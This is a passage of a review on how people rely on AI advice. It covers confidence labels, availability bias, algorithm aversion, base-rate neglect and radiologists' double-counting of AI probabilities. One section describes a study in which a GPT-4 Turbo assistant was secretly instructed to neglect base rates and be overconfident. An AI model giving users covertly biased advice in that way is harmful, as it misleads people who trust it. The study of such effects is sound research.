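An AI's stated confidence is a more useful cue than length or style if it reflects how likely the AI is to be right. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of solving each of 20 puzzles, so she can expect to solve six alone. An AI labels ten of its answers "high confidence", and eight of them are right. It labels the other ten "low confidence", and two of them are right. If she accepts the high-confidence answers and solves the other puzzles herself, she can expect 8 + 3 = 11 correct answers. If the labels were swapped, she could expect only 2 + 3 = 5, fewer than she would get alone.

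*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI's scripted answers were right half the time, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone.

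The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the confidence label matched the answer (high for right, low for wrong), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. The researchers also calculated an odds-based score for how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. It was 0.46 when the label showed high confidence and 0.14 when it showed low confidence. Low-confidence labels also made people much more likely to reject correct advice.

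Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading. A simpler explanation is that participants trusted advice labelled "high" and distrusted advice labelled "low" throughout. They would then do well when the labels were accurate and badly when they weren't, even if they never noticed the difference.

The puzzles may also have affected the results, because each one had the same confidence label for every participant. Medium confidence had the lowest over-reliance score, 0.07. If only the labels mattered, that score should have been between the scores for low and high confidence.

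The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues avoid this weakness. The same questions appeared about equally often with answers worded as not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and people's confidence in the answers rose at each step. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant whose wording accurately reflects its confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

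However, their own answers to the questions didn't improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone much if they have no better one. An accurate warning is more useful to people who know something the AI doesn't, like the participants who predicted students' results from three extra facts, or to people who can look the answer up.

### Which shortcuts have causal evidence

| Cue or shortcut | What the experimenters varied | Evidence that it affects people | What remains unclear |
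|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's wording, for the same questions | Strong for belief in the answer | How much it improves decisions |
| Length | The length of the explanation, for the same questions | Strong for belief in the answer | Whether the extra words or the extra reasons matter |
| Fit with a stereotype | The teacher's ethnic background | Mixed: an effect in one study but not among civil servants | Whether people give the advice more weight or just judge the teacher differently |
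| Anchoring | Whether people saw the AI's prediction | Strong for the harm from wrong advice, weak for anchoring as the cause | Whether people were anchored or trusted the AI too much |
| Fluency | Nothing that separates it from content | None from these experiments | Whether ease of reading matters at all |

Fluency is therefore only a possible explanation for why people trust well-written AI answers, and the same is partly true of anchoring. A better test of anchoring would use irrelevant numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did. Experimenters would show people an AI's estimate and tell them truthfully that it belongs to a different case. People would have no good reason to move their own estimates towards it, so any movement would be anchoring.

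## Availability: what comes easily to mind and its effect on reliance

Availability starts from the user's own memory, not from a number on the screen as anchoring does. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common events tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when an example is easy to recall for some other reason, such as being recent, frightening or odd.

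### Ease of recall or number of examples

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes ten studies of this shortcut. In one, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought that most of them were more common in first place. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. Paying people for accuracy in a similar experiment made no difference.

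In another study, people heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others.

These people may have judged by how easy recall felt, or they may have recalled more famous names and judged by the number. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated these two explanations. They asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness out of 10. Finding six examples was fairly easy and finding twelve was hard. Students who described six assertive occasions rated themselves at 6.3, and those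 who described twelve rated themselves at 5.2, although they had more evidence of being assertive. Students who described unassertive occasions rated their assertiveness at 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve.

That pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students. In a third, 78 students listened to music that supposedly made certain memories easier to recall. When the music could explain how easy or hard recall had felt, the pattern reversed, and students rated themselves more assertive after recalling twelve assertive examples than after six. They seem to have stopped judging their assertiveness by how easily examples came to mind once they had another explanation for that ease.

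The evidence for ease of recall is weaker than these three experiments suggest. A later project repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate, according to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). Either explanation predicts the results of the letter and name experiments, so those results don't depend on which one is right.

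Whether people judge by ease or by number matters more with AI assistants, which can produce examples without any effort from the user. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for twelve ways her new café could fail. If she had tried to think of twelve herself, the difficulty might have reassured her. If people judge by ease, the chatbot's list should worry her more than her own would, unless she discounts the ease as the students with the music did. If they judge by number, both lists should worry her equally. These are only predictions, and the failed replication is a reason to doubt that ease would have much effect.

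Availability could affect people who use AI in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| How availability could enter | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memories of an AI's successes and failures shape trust in it | A lawyer gives up a chatbot after it invents one court case | Direct for the effect of seeing errors, but not for memory as the cause |
| Memories of a user's own cases distort the judgement the AI is meant to help | A doctor who has just treated pneumonia suspects it in the next patient | Borrowed from doctors working without AI |
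| The AI's answer comes to mind first and crowds out others | A driver told "flat battery" never thinks of the alternator | Mostly theory, with some indirect evidence |

### Seeing an algorithm err

The best-known evidence that errors damage trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies using a simple statistical model, not a chatbot. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Before the predictions that counted, some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they did, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

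People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it and had less confidence in it, about 2.5 out of 5 compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although their forecasts in the practice round were wrong by an average of 27 percentile points and the model's by 23. The effect also appeared when 354 other people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in their own forecasts doesn't fully explain it.

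In two further studies, 410 and 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as they did, but seeing its results still made people less likely to choose it.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. This is clear under-reliance, because they had better evidence in the model's favour.

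Availability may be one reason people lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, since they may remember a machine's mistakes better than a person's. But Dietvorst and colleagues didn't measure what participants remembered. Participants may instead have expected near-perfect forecasts and corrected that belief when they saw the results. Losing some confidence would then be reasonable, and their mistake would be failing to compare the model with the alternative. To show that memory matters, experimenters would have to keep the errors equally large and make some of them easier to remember.

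### Errors at the beginning and at the end

If people judge an AI by what comes easily to mind, recent errors should usually lower their opinion of it more than old ones. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) analysed data from 111 people who reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a name supposedly supplied by an image classifier. The researchers had chosen the names themselves, 19 right and 21 wrong. Half of the people saw all the right names first, and half saw all the wrong ones first.

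Among people who had studied entomology, those who saw the right names first reported more trust on average over the session. But the average ratings would differ sharply even without any bias. People rated their trust after every five pictures, and someone who kept a perfect running score would have averaged about 80% correct across those ratings with the right names first and 17% with the wrong names first.

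A better test is how accurate people thought the classifier was at the end, when everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. The entomologists' estimates were still significantly lower when the errors came first. One entomologist noticed that the classifier improved but wrote that its early mistakes had been "too scandalous". On a final trust questionnaire, though, the effect of order narrowly missed significance.

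Early errors therefore did more damage than recent ones, the opposite of what availability predicts if recent events are the easiest to recall. It looks more like people formed a first impression and failed to revise it. Availability could still be involved if the early errors were the most memorable, but the experiment didn't test whether they were.

For people who knew little about insects, the order made no significant difference. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both cases, probably because they didn't recognise many of its errors and so couldn't recall them as warnings. Jones and colleagues' participants likewise learned to tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one only when they saw the correct answers.

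This matters for AI assistants because their wrong answers often look like right ones. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a user notices three in ten of its errors. Judging from memory, she would put its error rate at 3%. The traveller in the earlier example, who should check whenever the rate is above 5%, would then stop checking when she should continue. People who judge from memory can therefore rely too much on an AI whose errors are hard to spot and too little on one whose errors are obvious.

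### What people infer from one surprising answer

A glaring error can also damage trust because people take it as a sign of the AI's general ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection, meaning that people expect an AI to find the same things hard as they do.

For people, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose strong pupils fail an easy sum 2% of the time and weak pupils fail it 30% of the time. Failing it then multiplies the odds that a pupil is weak by 15. If strong pupils fail a hard sum 60% of the time and weak pupils fail it 90% of the time, failing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. But if an AI's failures are unrelated to what people find hard, both failures should count equally against it.

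Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. They then paid 911 people to predict its performance on one problem, showed them how it had done on another, and let them revise their prediction. Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do.

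People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were hard for humans, but this pattern was only about half as strong as when they predicted a person's performance. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. But Anthis and colleagues found only a small, non-significant difference between failures on simple and complex diagrams, so the size of the effect may depend on the task.

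A single impressive success can cause over-reliance in the same way. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve a problem and then saw whether that choice succeeded.

| Problems | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

After 60 such choices, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. 34% of people used the AI for everything when it had a name, a typewriter effect and other human touches, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Using the AI for everything would give an expected 13.2 correct answers and never using it 10.1, so over-reliance lost fewer correct answers here than avoiding the AI entirely.

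People also tend to see an AI's ability as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could use a person's performance on one task to predict their performance on another, but did poorly when predicting a language model's performance the same way.

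Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to surprising errors by Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed current and expectant parents only useless answers, taken from real conversations. In one group, 451 people saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other 454 saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as recommending a baby food. The stranger answers reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the more reasonable mistakes did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw the stranger answers chose a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

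Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange ones put people off a good tool, but this isn't clear evidence of availability. Participants rated Dewey straight after each conversation, when they could presumably remember either an ordinary mistake or a strange answer, so they more likely drew different conclusions from the two. If memory also mattered, the gap in ratings should grow over the following days, as people forgot the ordinary mistakes and remembered the strange answers.

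### Doctors' own recent cases

Availability can also distort the user's judgement before the AI gives any advice. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Past patients who attempted suicide are easier to remember than the larger number who did not, so the clinician may overestimate the risk.

Mamede and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested a similar effect in residents, who are qualified doctors training in a speciality. The residents first dealt with cases of certain diseases, then diagnosed new cases that looked similar but had different causes. Second-year residents tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. One earlier case was enough to cause this, according to a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*.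 When residents reviewed the findings systematically, their accuracy improved.

Reading about a disease may lead doctors to misdiagnose similar cases, just as seeing a patient with it can. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases and diagnosed eight cases six hours later. They averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. A chatbot's answer about an earlier patient might have the same effect, though that is an extrapolation.

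The effect isn't always easy to produce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used Mamede's method with 117 residents and found no significant availability bias. There is also little evidence from practice. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, reviewed 16 articles on emergency and intensive care, and only two reported on availability bias. One was an interview study. The other examined patients who were moved to intensive care soon after admission, and found availability bias less often than anchoring, confirmation bias or premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early).

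A recent case can also be good evidence. A doctor who saw three patients with flu this morning is right to suspect it in the fourth, because flu is probably going round. In the experiments, the earlier cases gave no such evidence about the later ones. Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote in an editorial on Mamede's study that it remained unclear how to tell when a shortcut such as availability "becomes a bias that impairs reasoning" (quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010).

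AI might reduce availability bias by reminding doctors how common each disease is. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist who has recently seen several aggressive breast cancers in young women and then overestimates the risk in a 30-year-old with vague symptoms and no risk factors. They write that AI shifts attention from remembered cases to statistics and list this influence as evidence-based, but their article is a viewpoint and doesn't test the idea. A PubMed search found no direct test, though one may exist elsewhere. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, compared ChatGPT with 265 residents in experiments that included availability bias, but the comparison shows how the model performs alone, not whether it helps doctors who use it.

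### When the AI's answer crowds out others

An AI's answer may become the possibility that comes most easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that once people have thought of one convincing scenario, they may find it harder to think of others, especially ones with a different outcome. They didn't test this idea in their ten studies. An assistant's answer is often detailed and convincing, so it could also make alternatives harder to think of.

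In availability errors, the correct answer never occurs to people, whereas with anchoring they at least consider the right quantity. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant why her houseplant is wilting and gets a clear explanation of overwatering may never think to check the roots for insects.

To measure crowding out directly, researchers would have to count the possibilities people consider with and without AI. The trial in Pakistan of doctors trained to use AI can't show whether they considered fewer possibilities, because its score depended mostly on the leading diagnosis.

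PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes research that offers some indirect evidence. People learned about a topic from either a language model or ordinary search results, then wrote advice about it. Those who used the language model wrote shorter and more generic advice. Their knowledge was also shallower when both groups saw the same facts. When both groups used Google, people who read its AI summary had shallower knowledge than those who followed links. This fits crowding out, but people may also have written less because they had put less work into learning.

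AI could also widen the range of possibilities people consider. Conti and colleagues suggest that it might protect doctors from premature closure by proposing alternative diagnoses. The effect may depend largely on whether the AI gives one answer or several. An experiment could compare people who get no advice, a single answer or a list of five, and count the plausible possibilities they think of that the AI didn't mention. If seeing the AI's answers makes it harder to think of others, that number should be lower for people who get advice than for those who don't, even if people given five answers consider more possibilities in total.

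### Varying recent cases and AI advice together

The largest gap is that no study has tested whether AI corrects the availability bias users already have. The design used with the 117 residents is a good starting point. Each resident first evaluated six cases, two of which were meant to create a bias, and then diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled the biasing cases the resident had seen, and four resembled those another group had seen, so each group could act as a control for the other.

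The new step would be to give residents AI advice on a random half of the later cases, with planted errors in some of it. For each case, residents would list every diagnosis they were considering, with probabilities that add up to 100%, before and after seeing any advice. On cases without advice, they would still take a second look, so the researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering.

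Suppose the disease from the earlier case is the wrong diagnosis for the new patient. Residents who haven't just seen the disease give it a 15% chance, and those who have give it 35%. The table shows what would happen if everyone moved 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate (a weight of advice of 0.4).

| AI advice | Disease not seen recently | Disease seen recently | Effect of the recent case |
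|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| AI puts the chance at 10% | 13% | 25% | 12 points |
| AI wrongly puts it at 60% | 33% | 45% | 12 points |

The effect of the recent case shrinks by the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong, because both groups move towards the same number. A smaller effect therefore doesn't show that AI has improved anyone's judgement. In the bottom row, both groups end up further from the truth than they would have been without advice. To tell whether judgement improved, the researchers would also have to measure accuracy.

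People might also give more weight to advice that matches a case they remember. If residents who had just seen the disease moved 60% of the way towards the AI's wrong estimate instead of 40%, their final estimate would be 50%, and the effect of the recent case would be 17 points instead of 12. Comparing how much weight the two groups give the advice would show whether a vivid memory makes a wrong suggestion more persuasive.

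The experiment would work only if recent cases affected the residents working without AI, which didn't happen reliably among the 117. Researchers would need a larger sample and should pilot the cases first. Otherwise, finding no availability bias with AI might only mean there was none to correct.

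## What AI advice does to estimates of risk and probability

Many decisions depend on how likely something is. A doctor may wait if she thinks a lump has a 2% chance of being cancer, but will order a biopsy if she thinks the chance is 40%. When people state a probability, researchers can compare it with the probability the evidence supports.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose an AI screens people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the people who have the disease and, wrongly, 9% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and the AI flags 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 981 flagged people have the disease, or about 9%. As a formula:

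Chance that a flag is right = (prevalence × share of true cases flagged) ÷ share of all people flagged

= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 = 9%

Odds give the same answer with less arithmetic. Before the flag, the odds that a person has the disease are 1 to 99. A flag is ten times as likely for someone with the disease as for someone without it (90% against 9%), so it multiplies the odds by ten. The new odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

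Someone who ignores the base rate knows that the AI catches 90% of cases and concludes that a flagged person is 90% likely to be ill. She has confused the share of ill people who get a flag with the share of flagged people who are ill.

A person can also neglect the base rate only partly. Rastogi and colleagues model this with an exponent below 1 on the prior odds. With an exponent of 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 10. The flag then raises the odds to even, so she puts the chance of disease at 50%.

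How much harm the neglect does depends on how common the disease is.

| People with the disease | Chance that a flagged person has it | Estimate if the base rate is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% |
| 50% | 91% | 90% |

Base-rate neglect is therefore almost invisible in an experiment where half the cases are positive, and serious in screening, where few are.

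### An AI trained on the wrong mix of patients

An AI can also have a distorted base rate if its training data contain too many cases of one kind. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how this combines with people's own neglect of base rates. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever, based on ten nonspecific symptoms. They told participants that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe.

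Each person judged 60 patients with each of two AIs, choosing a disease before and after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers trained both AIs on synthetic data, one on equal numbers of cases of each of the three diseases and the other on a set that was about 90% dengue. Each AI was wrong about exactly half of the patients people saw.

The regression results imply that participants initially chose dengue for about a quarter of patients. This fell to about 22% after advice from the balanced AI and rose to about 34% after advice from the unbalanced AI. The paper reports that class imbalance doubled the odds of choosing dengue after advice, but this is relative to the balanced AI's effect. Compared with participants' own first answers, the odds rose by 58% after the unbalanced AI's advice.

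Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, also changed. As they worked through the patients, they chose dengue more often with the unbalanced AI and less often with the balanced one. People seem to have absorbed the AI's base rate as well as followed its answers, so von Felten and colleagues describe two biases that reinforce each other. They added this analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so it needs repeating.

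They also conclude that participants mostly took dengue's rarity into account at the start, because they chose it less often than a cold. But participants chose dengue for a quarter of patients, which is a very large share for a disease with six local cases. Someone who took the instructions seriously would almost never have chosen dengue based on nonspecific symptoms.

However, the cases did not match the instructions. The three diseases were about equally common among the balanced AI's patients, and dengue was over-represented among the unbalanced AI's. A participant who rejected a diagnosis of dengue because the instructions described it as rare would often have been marked wrong. The reliance figures are therefore hard to interpret. People switched to the unbalanced AI's correct advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. The researchers suggest that people had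 noticed the AI's bias and stopped trusting it, but participants who applied Bayes' rule to the rates in the instructions would also have refused to diagnose dengue.

### What "rare" means to a chatbot

Patients are often given a base rate as a word rather than a number, and may ask a chatbot what the word means. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered such questions in March 2025. It compared their answers with an earlier review of how people interpret the words and with the European Commission's guidance on describing side effects.

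| Word | People's average | Chatbots' average | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.2% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 1% to 10% |
| Very common | 60.1% | 64.8% | 10% or more |

Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly will still get a wrong answer if they start from a wrong base rate. In the screening example, a person who takes "rare" to mean 4% would give a flagged case a 29% chance of being real. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the correct chance would be 1%.

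The researchers warn that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings, because their figures are closer to lay usage than to the guidance. But for the first three words in the table, the chatbots' average is closer to the guidance than people's average is. A patient who thinks "rare" means 10% and hears 4% has been given a more accurate figure, though it is still far too high. The study tested only models, so it doesn't show what patients would believe after reading the answers.

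When the prompt didn't demand a number, ChatGPT gave none in 93.5% of its answers and Claude gave none in 30.9%. The chatbots were more likely to leave out a number when the question was worded anxiously or the illness was severe, which is when a patient might most want one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Many AI systems report a probability instead of a flag. Combining that probability with one's own judgement is harder than it looks, because both may be based on the same evidence.

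Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray that is six times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a 40% chance. An AI has picked up the same shadow and also reports 40%. Its figure gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by six again to reach 36 to 9, or 80%.

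*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake among professional radiologists. The experiment, first reported in 2023, had 227 participants and used the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists moved a slider to show how likely each condition was. Along with the X-ray, they sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an image-recognition model called CheXpert, or both. They knew that CheXpert, which dates from 2019, uses only the X-ray.

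The researchers had no definitive test for most of the conditions, so they asked five experienced chest specialists for probabilities and counted a condition as present if their average probability was above 50%. By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the radiologist's judgement and CheXpert's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

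Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their errors by 4%. AI predictions that a condition was very unlikely improved the radiologists' estimates, while predictions in the middle of the range made them worse.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model much like the one by Rastogi and colleagues, with an exponent for each source of evidence. They fitted it to the 68 radiologists who had judged the same X-rays with and without AI:

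Final odds = (odds from own reading)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the AI's evidence is the number by which it multiplies the odds, six in the example. An exponent of 1 would give that evidence full weight, so the radiologists heavily underweighted it. The best-fitting version of the model also assumed that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

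The two mistakes partly cancel out. In the example, the AI's factor of six shrinks to about 1.6, and the radiologist ends up at 53% instead of 80%, which is still too high because she should have stayed at 40%.

Underweighting alone could never make radiologists worse off, because they would still move in the right direction, but double-counting can move them in the wrong one. Suppose the radiologist had put the chance at 70% and the AI, looking at the same X-ray, reported 40%. Normally she should lower her estimate. But 40% is well above the base rate of 10%, so if she treats it as new evidence, it seems to support her, and with the estimated exponents she would raise her estimate to 77%.

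The researchers tested this by sorting the cases by the effect double-counting should have. The AI reduced radiologists' average error by 9.5 percentage points in cases where double-counting should move them the right way without overshooting, and increased it by 4.2 points where double-counting should move them the wrong way. This is good evidence for double-counting, because underweighting alone should reduce error in both groups. The specialists' verdicts could be wrong, but the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

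*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses mathematics alone to reach a similar conclusion, that seeing an informative AI prediction can make people's decisions worse if they misjudge how much their information overlaps with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

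### Do people update by multiplying odds?

The exponents depend on the model behind them, and a newer experiment casts doubt on that model. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

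Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. If they had updated by multiplying the odds, advice would have moved them most when they were unsure. For example, a verdict that doubles the odds raises an estimate of 50% to 67%, but an estimate of 5% only to 9.5%.

They also hardly moved when the AI agreed with them. After an "over 21" verdict, the average change was indistinguishable from zero among estimates already above about 62%. Under Bayes' rule, a second opinion that agrees should usually make people somewhat surer, unless it repeats what they already know.

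Kovach and colleagues found that two other models predicted the average estimates better than the one with exponents. In one of them, people shift their belief part of the way towards the nearest belief that is compatible with the AI's verdict. If their belief is already compatible, they don't change it.

This doesn't show that radiologists use the same rule. CheXpert gave them a probability, while the participants who judged faces saw only which side the AI favoured. A radiologist's estimate can differ from CheXpert's even when both favour the same side, for instance if hers is 95% and CheXpert's is 60%. Still, the result is a reason to treat 0.88 and 0.26 as a summary of how the radiologists behaved, not as a measurement of how people weigh evidence in general.

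### Patients who recover anyway

In the experiments so far, people judged one case at a time. Doctors also have to learn from a series of patients whether a treatment works, and an AI's classification can interfere with that learning. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the drug had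 no effect.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient. The researchers defined its true effectiveness as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
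| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients labeled "high sensitivity", although the recoveries did not support the difference. They also believed that a useless drug worked.

The AI can't be the whole cause of the second mistake. Physicians rated the drug 47 out of 100 for patients labeled "low sensitivity", even though the label implied little benefit and the recovery data showed none. They probably paid too little attention to how many patients recovered without the drug, which is a form of base-rate neglect. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and some physicians may have just reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%.

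Following the labels also reduced what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, they left on average only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to reliably estimate the recovery rate without the drug. A doctor who believes a drug works for a certain group has a good reason to treat all of them, but then can't find out how they would have done without it.

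Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable for the physicians to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. That could justify treating more of the patients labelled as sensitive, at least at first. It does less to justify their final ratings of the drug, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

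No group received labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show whether an AI's classification misleads doctors more than a colleague's would. The researchers' earlier experiments with the public produced the same pattern.

### Forecasting with a biased assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an assistant designed to reason badly would make people's estimates worse. In November 2023, 991 participants forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea.

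Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to forecast carefully, starting from the base rate of similar past events. The other group's assistant had hidden instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A third group had an older, weaker model that wouldn't make forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants directly for forecasts, the biased one was less accurate on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the careful one.

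Both assistants nevertheless reduced average error compared with the group that had the weaker model, by 24% for the careful assistant and 28% for the biased one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

Much of this tie comes from one question about the computing power of the bitcoin network. The answer was an enormous number that few people would know, and some seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The biased assistant's figures were far too high, but they still showed people that the answer was very large. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results.

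The biased assistant's remaining benefit probably came from preventing wild guesses. Participants could type in any number, and someone with no idea how many flights take off in a day can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is much worse than a forecast that is 46% too high. But the assistant seems to have made the typical forecast worse. When Schoenegger and colleagues used each group's median instead of the average, again without the bitcoin question, the error score was 0.28 with the biased assistant, 0.15 with the weaker model and 0.11 with the careful assistant.

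The experiment is weaker evidence about base-rate neglect than its design suggests. The main questions were about quantities, not probabilities, so the answers can't show whether users picked up the assistant's base-rate neglect or overconfidence. There was also no group that worked without a chatbot. A better test would use questions on which people already have a rough idea of the probability, because a biased assistant has more room to make those estimates worse.

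### From estimated risk to decisions

People with an accurate estimate of a risk must still decide what to do about it. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing trial, for example, must weigh that risk against the harm of jailing someone who would have turned up. Some courts use risk scores, and supporters of the scores often assume that they improve the estimate and leave the weighing to the judge.

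Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption in May 2020 with 2,140 members of the public. Some considered whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. About half of each group saw a risk score from a statistical model trained on real cases. The models were only moderately accurate, ranking a risky case above a safe one about 67% of the time for defendants and 69% for loans.

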